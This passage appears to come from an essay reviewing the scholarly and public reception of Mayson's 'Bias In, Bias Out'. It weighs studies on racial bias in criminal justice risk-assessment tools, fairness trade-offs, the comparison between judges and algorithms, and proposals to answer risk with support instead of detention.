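Next, Zilka and colleagues estimated how many offences lay behind those arrests. They took arrest rates from two surveys. In one, people reported their own drug use and drunk driving and whether police had arrested them. In the other, crime victims described the offender and said whether an arrest followed. Dividing arrests by the arrest rate gives an estimate of total offences. For example, ten arrests imply 200 offences if police make an arrest for 5% of them, but 100 if they make one for 10%. The researchers distributed the offences that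 had not led to an arrest at random among people of the same race, sex and age group, giving more to those with more arrests for that kind of crime. They then matched people again, this time on estimated offences.

| Tool | Black–white gap, matched on arrests | Black–white gap, matched on estimated offences |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.1 points | 7.1 points |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9 points | 4.7 points |
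| Offender Group Reconviction Scale | 0.5 points | 4.5 points |
| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument | 2.8 points | 10.7 points |

The gaps are percentages of each tool's score range. Some increase was almost inevitable, because if police arrest black people more often for the same offences and the tools count past arrests, black people will score higher than others with the same estimated offences. The size of the gap is the useful finding, because it makes an audit based on arrests alone look far too reassuring.

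The two Public Safety Assessment scales are also relevant to Mayson's advice to predict something closer to serious harm. The gap is smaller on the scale for violent arrests, and Zilka and colleagues suspect that drug and drunk-driving arrests explain much of the difference. But a gap of 4.7 points remains, which is consistent with Mayson's warning that a narrower target variable may still be distorted.

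These numbers are rough, partly because the arrest rates are national while the people all come from one county. Survey answers may also be wrong, and there are no data on how unrecorded offences are distributed among people with arrest records. The black–white gap persisted when the researchers varied their assumptions. The results for Hispanic people were unstable, partly because the victim survey had too few cases to estimate separate arrest rates for them.

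In *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*, Berk and Elzarka (2019) studied 300,000 people who had appeared in court soon after an arrest. Among those released, recorded rearrest rates barely differed by race, with 58% of white people and 56% of black people having no new arrest. After the researchers dropped juvenile records and earlier arrests for minor offences, their model predicted no arrest for 54% of white people and 55% of black people, and these predictions were wrong 32% and 31% of the time, respectively. This result fits Mayson's view that racial gaps in predictions come mainly from gaps in the target variable, but the study can't show whether arrests matched crimes.

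### The cost of equal results

Mayson's practical objection to equalising a tool's results is that doing so makes the tool less accurate and burdens black communities. Researchers can use data to check both claims.

Mayson's evidence for the loss of accuracy comes from Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who used ProPublica's Broward County data to calculate the effect of equalising false-positive rates without detaining more people in total. They found that violent crime would rise by 7% and that 17% of the people detained would be low-risk defendants.

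She uses Richard Berk's work on juvenile offenders to discuss the burden on black communities. Berk altered a tool so that it labelled equal shares of black and white juveniles high risk. The false-positive rate was then 4% for black juveniles and 9% for white ones, but the tool missed 50% of rearrests among black juveniles and 40% among white ones. The missed rearrests could leave black neighbours less safe.

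Those figures look less damaging beside those of the original tool, which had a false-positive rate of 28% for black juveniles. In Berk's data, 140 of every 1,000 black juveniles were rearrested for a violent crime. At the rates Mayson reports, the altered tool would reduce false positives in a group of 1,000 from about 240 to about 35, but increase missed rearrests from about 50 to about 70. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed violent crime is than a needless high-risk label. The altered tool labelled far fewer juveniles of either race high risk, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of equalising.

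In another test, Berk equalised the ratio of false positives to false negatives. As Mayson reports, the racial gap in false-positive rates widened from 12 to 14 percentage points. But the rates themselves fell, from 28% to 22% for black juveniles and from 16% to 8% for white juveniles.

Her appendix combines Berk's base rates with hypothetical error rates. Out of 1,000 juveniles in each group, 140 black and 40 white juveniles are rearrested. With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 80% in both groups, the errors are

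| | Black juveniles | White juveniles |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly labelled high risk | 86 | 96 |
| Rearrests missed | 112 | 32 |
| Total errors | 198 | 128 |

Groups with equal error rates can therefore have very unequal numbers of errors. The gap in total errors grows further if the system contains more black juveniles than white ones. But the example gives equal weight to a needless label and a missed violent crime, and it doesn't compare the equalised tool with an unadjusted one. It does show that equal rates don't guarantee equal burdens. Mayson says only that equalising the rates might increase the burden on black communities, and the example doesn't establish that it does.

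### Accuracy about what?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, cite that appendix as an example of the view they reject. They argue that a fairness adjustment may make a tool worse at predicting arrest without making it worse at predicting crime. If arrest data exaggerate the danger from black defendants, lowering their scores could even make the tool better at predicting crime.

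Researchers first estimated how race affected COMPAS scores in ProPublica's data. Using three statistical methods that match or reweight people so that their other recorded traits are similar, they estimated that black defendants' scores were 12% to 19% higher than those of comparable people. These estimates measure the effect of race only if the records include every important difference between the groups.

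Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also trained a standard model on the data and found that it widened the racial gap. Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high-risk label in the original data, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. They conclude that such models amplify bias as well as reproducing it, which would mean that the mirror in Mayson's metaphor distorts what it reflects.

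But the outcome in this test was the COMPAS label itself, with scores of six to ten counted as high risk. The model was predicting another tool's ratings, much as a model in Rambachan and Roth's framework might predict police searches. Yes-or-no predictions can exaggerate gaps even when the underlying probabilities are right. If 60% of people with a certain record have a high-risk label, a model that picks the more likely answer will label all of them high risk. The result is a good reason to be careful with cutoffs. It doesn't show that COMPAS amplified bias in arrest data, because ProPublica's records describe people COMPAS had already scored, not the people whose data Northpointe used to build it.

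The researchers then searched for a version of the model that labelled nearly equal shares of each group high risk. Accuracy fell by 31% for black defendants and 4.5% for everyone else. With follow-up data on reoffending, they counted the two kinds of error:

| | Black defendants, before and after | Others, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk people labelled high risk | 63 → 2 | 27 → 1 |
| High-risk people labelled low risk | 107 → 250 | 124 → 171 |

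The article sometimes swaps the names of these errors, so the table follows its definitions. Judged by the measured outcome, the adjusted model made more mistakes in total, as Mayson would expect. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that many of the extra "mistakes" may be corrections, because a rearrest doesn't prove that someone was more dangerous than a person the police never caught.

That could be true, but their data can't establish it, since they have no record of actual offending either. They accept that an adjustment could go too far, but say it doesn't reduce safety if it removes no more than the racial bias in arrests. Equal shares of high-risk labels would meet that condition only if that bias explained essentially the whole gap. In support, they cite studies that found no higher rate of violent crime among black Americans after controlling for conditions such as poverty and neighbourhood.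 Mayson attributes differences in offending to those same conditions, so studies that control for them don't show that base rates are equal.

Emily Black and colleagues give them a better argument by pointing out that designers can usually find several models with about the same accuracy, some with smaller racial gaps than others. A designer who stops at the first accurate model may therefore accept a larger disparity without gaining accuracy. This weakens any assumption that every reduction in disparity lowers accuracy, although choosing a different model doesn't make all the error rates equal when base rates differ.

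Cofone and Khern-am-nuai agree with Mayson about the problem with arrest data, but they would adjust the predictions, while she would have the state stop predicting arrest. Her objection to such proposals is that nobody knows how large the adjustment should be. The Harris County estimates reduce that uncertainty a little, but they depend on too many assumptions to be used to set a correction for a real tool.

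### Predicting who needs help

The trade-off from equalising was small in a project that used predictions to offer social services. For *Case Study*, Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020) worked with the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office, which prosecutes misdemeanors. Its staff wanted to prepare individual plans, such as treatment instead of ordinary sentencing, for people likely to return with a new case, but had time to prepare only about 150.

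The researchers used records from 1995 to 2017 to predict who would have a new case or jail booking within six months. Among 415,614 people with more than one earlier case or booking, 4.4% had a new one in the first half of 2017. Of the 150 people the model ranked most likely to have one, 109 (73%) did. In a later test on data the researchers didn't have when they built the model, the figure was 69%.

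Predicting arrests and bookings was less of a problem here than in a bail tool. Staff would use a plan only if the person came back, so they needed to predict contact with the system, whatever its cause. A false positive wasted staff time but didn't send anyone to jail.

Rodolfa and colleagues therefore worried about the people the programme would miss. They measured fairness by recall, the share of returning people whom the model had selected (one minus the false-negative rate). Recall was very low for every group, at 0.66% for white people and no more than 0.81% for any other group, because the programme had only 150 places and 18,374 people returned. Hispanic people were clearly underrepresented.

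The researchers considered two goals. One was equal recall across groups, and the other was higher recall for groups whose members returned more often, which they hoped would narrow existing disparities. Meeting either goal by adding places would have expanded the list to 218 or 228 people. When they kept the list at 150 and used different cutoffs by race, the share of correct choices fell from 72.7% to 70.7%, or three fewer people correctly chosen. The equal-recall list included more Hispanic people but fewer black people than the unadjusted list.

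The Los Angeles model chose 150 people from more than 400,000, so there were probably many others with nearly the same score who could replace some of those chosen. A bail tool that labels a third of defendants high risk is unlikely to become fairer with so little loss of accuracy. The researchers also published before the office was using the system regularly, and they had no results on whether the plans kept people out of court.

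Different cutoffs break the single-threshold rule, but Mayson's concession about algorithms used to provide a benefit may cover Rodolfa and colleagues' algorithm. They summarise her as arguing for "restraint in the use of any predictions", especially for punishments such as denying bail. This summary reflects her limits on detention but omits her defence of algorithms and her proposal to answer high risk with support. They describe her position more accurately when they add that she seems less troubled by supportive uses like theirs.

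## How did it enter the dispute over whether courts should use risk tools?

Mayson's article appeared while reformers were dividing over risk assessment tools. In 2017 several criminal defence organisations, including Gideon's Promise, had said that concerns about racial bias should shape how courts used pretrial tools but shouldn't deter courts from using them (quoted in Green 2018). But in August 2018 more than 100 civil rights organisations began a joint statement by saying that jurisdictions should not use such tools in pretrial decisions.

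The same dispute arose over sentencing in Pennsylvania. State law required the sentencing commission to create a risk assessment tool, and by the end of 2018 officials had worked on it for eight years. Mayson describes a packed public hearing in Philadelphia in June 2018, where one resident after another spoke against the tool. They said that its reliance on criminal history would harm black defendants more than others, and that the chance of arrest reflects how police behave more than how dangerous someone is. Several asked why the system focused so much on the risk of failure when it could be improving people's chances of success. The commission held five more hearings in December and met considerable opposition. When the article went to press, Mayson thought grassroots groups had effectively halted the project.

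They had only delayed the tool. The commission adopted a revised version in September 2019, and it took effect in July 2020. Its developers wanted the score to identify people for whom the judge should order a fuller report on risks and needs, and had never meant it to set the sentence.

### The case against going back to judges

Mayson thinks the speakers in Philadelphia made a profound criticism of all state coercion based on risk, not just risk tools. Judges were already jailing people because they seemed dangerous, so most of what the speakers said applied to judges' decisions too.

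Mayson's argument begins with how a judge decides without a risk tool. The judge still has to guess whether the defendant will be arrested again and relies heavily on the criminal record, so any racial skew in the record affects the guess even if the judge has no prejudice.

She then argues that judges probably do worse than the tools. Judges may be prejudiced, consciously or not, and they tend to give too much weight to whatever stands out, such as the current charge. Mayson cites a 2016 review of tools used in probation and parole, which found structured assessments more accurate than unstructured ones. She also cites two studies in which racial disparity seemed to come from how people responded to the scores rather than from the scores.

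Mayson's last point is that risk tools are easier to examine than judges. A judge may not know why she considers someone a bad risk, and nobody can inspect her reasoning, but researchers can run a tool on thousands of old cases and count its errors by race. A state that dropped its tools would therefore keep the disparity and find it harder to see. Researchers could still measure it, since many of the studies Mayson relies on found racial disparities in human decisions that involved no algorithm.

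Mayson concedes that the evidence for tools predicting better than people is "not watertight", and one study found that untrained volunteers did nearly as well as COMPAS. She accepts that a thoughtful judge may do better than a crude tool. She also acknowledges that scores can look more scientific than they are, that some vendors keep their formulas secret, that a bad tool can do damage on a much larger scale than a bad judge, and that officials may find a tool hard to change once they depend on it. Her last concession is that if a court adds a tool to a judge's own predictions, the racial effects of the two may compound. This matters a lot because courts normally use the tools this way.

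### How do judges compare with tools?

A review from March 2026 allows a check on the comparison, although it doesn't cite Mayson. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, describe the two kinds of prediction as

$$\hat{Y}_M = f(X), \qquad \hat{Y}_H = g(X, U, \varepsilon)$$

The tool's prediction depends only on recorded facts X, such as age and past convictions. The judge's prediction also depends on U, relevant facts that nobody entered in the database, and on ε, noise such as the judge's tiredness or the defendant's manner. Judges could therefore predict better than the tool because they know more, or worse because irrelevant things distract them.

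It is hard to find out which. Researchers can see whom a judge jailed but not what the judge predicted, and the judge may have had other reasons for the decision, such as deserved punishment at sentencing. Researchers also can't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, which is the selective labels problem again.

The best evidence for Mayson comes from a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who trained a machine-learning model on bail cases. The judges had released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. In the researchers' simulations, following the model could have reduced crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%, and could have narrowed racial disparities at the same time. ("Crime" here mostly means missing court.)

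But that model was built for research, and most tools in use are much simpler. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues compared judges with the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool, and found that the tool made more mistakes and had a higher false-positive rate. Laboratory experiments have also had mixed results, on both accuracy and racial fairness. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the results may depend on the tool.

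This evidence doesn't support Mayson's statement that there is "every reason to expect" more racial disparity from judges than from algorithms, though that may be true of some judges and some tools. Her more modest claim that removing the tool doesn't remove the disparity still holds, because it requires only that judges rely on unequal records.

In practice, though, courts choose whether judges decide with or without a risk score. In the first randomised trial of this kind in real courts, covering 1,891 cases, judges followed the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations about 70% of the time. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without a score, and this held across race and gender. In Virginia, where judges could depart from a sentencing tool's advice, the departures tended to lengthen black defendants' sentences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that tools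 have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

These results are awkward for both sides. If tools hardly change what judges do, abolishing them will hardly reduce racial disparity, which is roughly what Mayson told the abolitionists. But tools also won't bring the consistency she hopes for if judges keep deciding as they did before. Her article explicitly sets aside the "messy realities of implementation", which much of the later evidence concerns.

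### Answering risk with support

Mayson doesn't think better predictions would give courts stronger grounds for locking people up, because she separates risk from blame. Blame is a moral judgment about something a person chose to do, and it can justify punishment. Risk is only an estimate of what may happen if nothing changes, and a victim of circumstances may be as risky as a ruthless manipulator. Since that estimate cannot justify punishment on its own, she argues that the state should look for whatever response prevents the most harm with the least burden.

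Detention prevents crime outside the jail while it lasts, but may make people more likely to offend afterwards. The evidence for electronic monitoring is weak. Crime and arrest tend to follow from disadvantage, and restraining risky people adds to that disadvantage. So Mayson proposes that the default response to risk should be help with housing, work, treatment or a suspended driving licence. She adds that resolving cases faster would cut pretrial risk considerably, because defendants would have less time to miss court or be arrested.

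Mayson makes an exception that would still let the state restrain or detain people who pose an acute threat to an identifiable person or group. The exception is sensible but hard to apply with the tools she defends. A score for the chance of any new arrest does not show whether a man is about to attack his former wife. The judge would need evidence about the particular case, such as recent threats, and would then be making the kind of personal prediction that Mayson distrusts.

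Her main example is Supervision to Aid Reentry, a reentry court in Philadelphia where she had volunteered as a law clerk. Two federal judges ran it for people leaving prison with a medium-to-high risk of violent reoffending. At each session the judge asked participants how they were doing and what would help. Staff and volunteers found them housing and jobs, law students dealt with their old traffic fines, and a university offered therapy. Over eleven years, 15% of participants were rearrested or had their parole revoked, compared with 35.8% of similar people outside the programme.

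The difference is large, but it doesn't by itself show that the programme caused it. The people who joined may have been more determined to change, or staff may have chosen those with better prospects, and court records don't capture either. Suppose the programme had no effect, and that determined people fail 15% of the time and everyone else 40%. If all the participants were determined but only one in six non-participants were, the failure rates would be 15% and 35.8%, exactly as reported. Revocation is also partly a decision by officials, who may be more forgiving of participants they know well. The figures come from the judges' own annual report. Offering scarce places by lottery would be a much fairer test.

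Mayson admits that there is little evidence about what works for individuals, whether support or restraint. She also describes how support can go wrong under "focused deterrence", in which police pick out the people most likely to be involved in violence, offer them help and threaten them with heavier punishment for small offences. In practice, she says, the help tends to be neglected.

An early review, the Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Algorithms, Race, and Reentry* (2019), accepted most of Mayson's analysis of the tools but doubted that many places had the resources for her remedy. The Philadelphia court depended on university volunteers, whom rural counties don't have. If each county designed its own programme, similar defendants in the same state would get different treatment. Some counties would refuse to provide any help, so the reviewer thought Mayson needed a "Plan B"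 for courts that kept using the scores without it.

The review's best objection is that a state could call mandatory drug treatment or classes "support". If its tool produced more false positives among black defendants, the state would then impose that support on more black people who didn't need it. Mayson's view that extra false positives are an asset is convincing only if people can decline the help. New York's supervised release programme, another of her examples, comes closer to meeting this condition because its referrals to social services are voluntary, although participants still have to check in regularly. She could answer the objection by requiring that the help be voluntary, since her proposal otherwise permits a milder form of the coercion she wants to replace.

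### Critics who want a deeper break

In *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* (2020), Ben Green, then at Harvard, shares much of Mayson's diagnosis. He distinguishes biased records from real inequality between groups, and notes that she draws a similar distinction. He imagines a tool that predicts perfectly who will reoffend. Its error rate would be zero for every race, but if oppression had made reoffending more common among black defendants, it would still send them to jail at a higher rate. Green also cites Mayson among those who would respond to risk with support instead of punishment.

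Green disagrees with Mayson about what the tools do in the meantime. He thinks reformers can't count on them to reduce jailing, because officials can adjust them at will. In some tools, the rearrest rate for the highest risk category has been as low as 3.8%. After several released defendants facing gun charges were rearrested, New Jersey changed its tool to recommend detention for everyone on those charges, whatever their predicted risk. In 2017 federal immigration officials changed theirs to recommend detention in every case. Green also argues that the tools make jailing people for being risky look neutral and modern, which reduces the pressure for larger changes. He wants reforms that shrink the prison system, with the eventual aim of abolishing prisons.

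Green lists Mayson's article among works that pose a "false choice" between adopting tools and doing nothing. This is only partly fair, because she does compare tools with unaided judges, but she also proposes changing what follows from the prediction, which is one of the alternatives he recommends. Her best reply is that immigration officials could have detained everybody without any tool, and that the altered tool at least left visible evidence of the policy. His examples still weaken her proposal, because if officials can change a tool's recommendation from release to detention, they can also order detention for people whose scores were supposed to get them housing.

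Part of Green's mathematical argument is weaker. He treats predictive parity and calibration as formal equality, and equal error rates as substantive equality. He then says the impossibility theorem proves that formal equality produces substantive inequality when society is unequal. But the perfect tool he imagines has equal error rates, and using it would still lead to more black people being jailed. Equal error rates therefore can't be what he means by substantive equality, and his argument rests on unequal base rates, as Mayson's does.

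The law professor Jessica Eaglin criticizes the comparison with judges itself. Her article *Racializing Algorithms* (2023) uses *Bias In, Bias Out* as its "paradigmatic example" of a common way of defending the tools. As she reads it, Mayson treats a prejudiced judge as the only alternative to an algorithm and argues that the judge would be worse. Eaglin replies that studies of racial disparity in courts aren't necessarily evidence of prejudice in individual judges, because racism also works through laws and institutions. She also thinks it makes little sense to look for the effect of race by imagining two people who are identical except for their race.

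She adds that by treating people as too prejudiced to be trusted without a machine's help, the argument makes racism look like a fact of nature instead of something people made and could change. That belief makes the tools seem morally right and relatively cheap, and draws attention away from structural reforms such as investment in care. Eaglin points out that the tools aren't cheap, because the federal government has spent decades paying for the criminal records they use and promoting their adoption.

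She is right that a disparity in jailing doesn't reveal what judges predicted, a problem that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also raise. But she is wrong to say that Mayson treats racial inequality narrowly as the product of unequal treatment by individual officials. Mayson's article attributes crime and arrest risk to "structural forces" and says that only reducing social inequality will finally solve the problem. Her best answer is to rely on her point about unequal records, which doesn't depend on prejudice.

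Eaglin's other criticism, which is harder to answer, is that both sides of the debate about using race as an input treat race as a fixed fact about a person. Mayson's New Orleans remedy, which gives a black man's arrests less weight, requires somebody to decide who counts as black. Mayson can say that race here stands for how police have treated someone, but the state or a vendor would still have to assign the category. Eaglin wants legal scholars to expose such assumptions. She doesn't ask courts to abolish the tools, because she thinks abolition could leave the same assumptions in place. Her proposal therefore gives little guidance to a court deciding whether to use a tool.

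*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, bears on Mayson's decision to study prediction apart from its use, although it doesn't cite *Bias In, Bias Out* and so isn't part of its reception. Narayanan co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning and came away disillusioned. He now argues that fairness belongs to a whole decision-making system, including the officials and the rules for appeal, and that little can be learned about it from an algorithm's statistics. In Kentucky, judges in mostly white rural counties responded to a new pretrial tool by releasing more people than judges in racially mixed cities did. White defendants therefore gained more across the state, which an audit of the scores alone would have missed, although black and white defendants in the same county gained about equally.

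Narayanan also asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Some people object to jailing anyone for a crime they haven't committed, whatever the error rates. Mayson leaves that debate out of her article, but her later work comes closer to it. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022), which Narayanan discusses, she and Megan Stevenson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short time in jail is a grave harm, and Mayson and Stevenson concluded that no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify detention. If that is right, a court could still use its tool to decide whom to help, but should not use the score to jail anyone.

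Narayanan is more cautious than Green about whether small improvements get in the way of large ones. Many scholars say they do, but he notes that the claim is hard to test. So the disagreement between Mayson and the abolitionists depends partly on a prediction about politics that neither side can support with much data.

### Who used the article outside universities?

Some public bodies have made the article available, but this does not show whether any official read it or agreed with it. The Washington State courts' Minority and Justice Commission hosts a copy. The National Institute of Corrections, a federal agency that supports prisons and jails, reproduces Mayson's abstract beside a notice that its links are not endorsements.

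Campaigners have made more active use of the paper. Mapping Pretrial Injustice, a website about pretrial tools created by the advocacy groups MediaJustice and Movement Alliance Project, opens its page on biased data with a passage from Mayson's abstract, in which she writes that algorithms reveal "the inequality inherent in all prediction". The groups then argue that tools trained on police and court records reproduce the bias of those records and amplify the bias in society. They give the example of Amazon's recruitment software, which learned to reject women. This fairly represents half of Mayson's argument. The quoted words also cover judges' predictions, but the groups direct their criticism at the tools, and readers could easily take her for an opponent of risk tools.

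None of these uses is evidence that a court, commission or legislature changed a decision because of the article. Pennsylvania's plan to let scores trigger a fuller report comes closest to what Mayson wanted. She called that kind of limit on a score "a step in the right direction". But the commission's developers had described the plan by May 2018, five months before she posted her draft.
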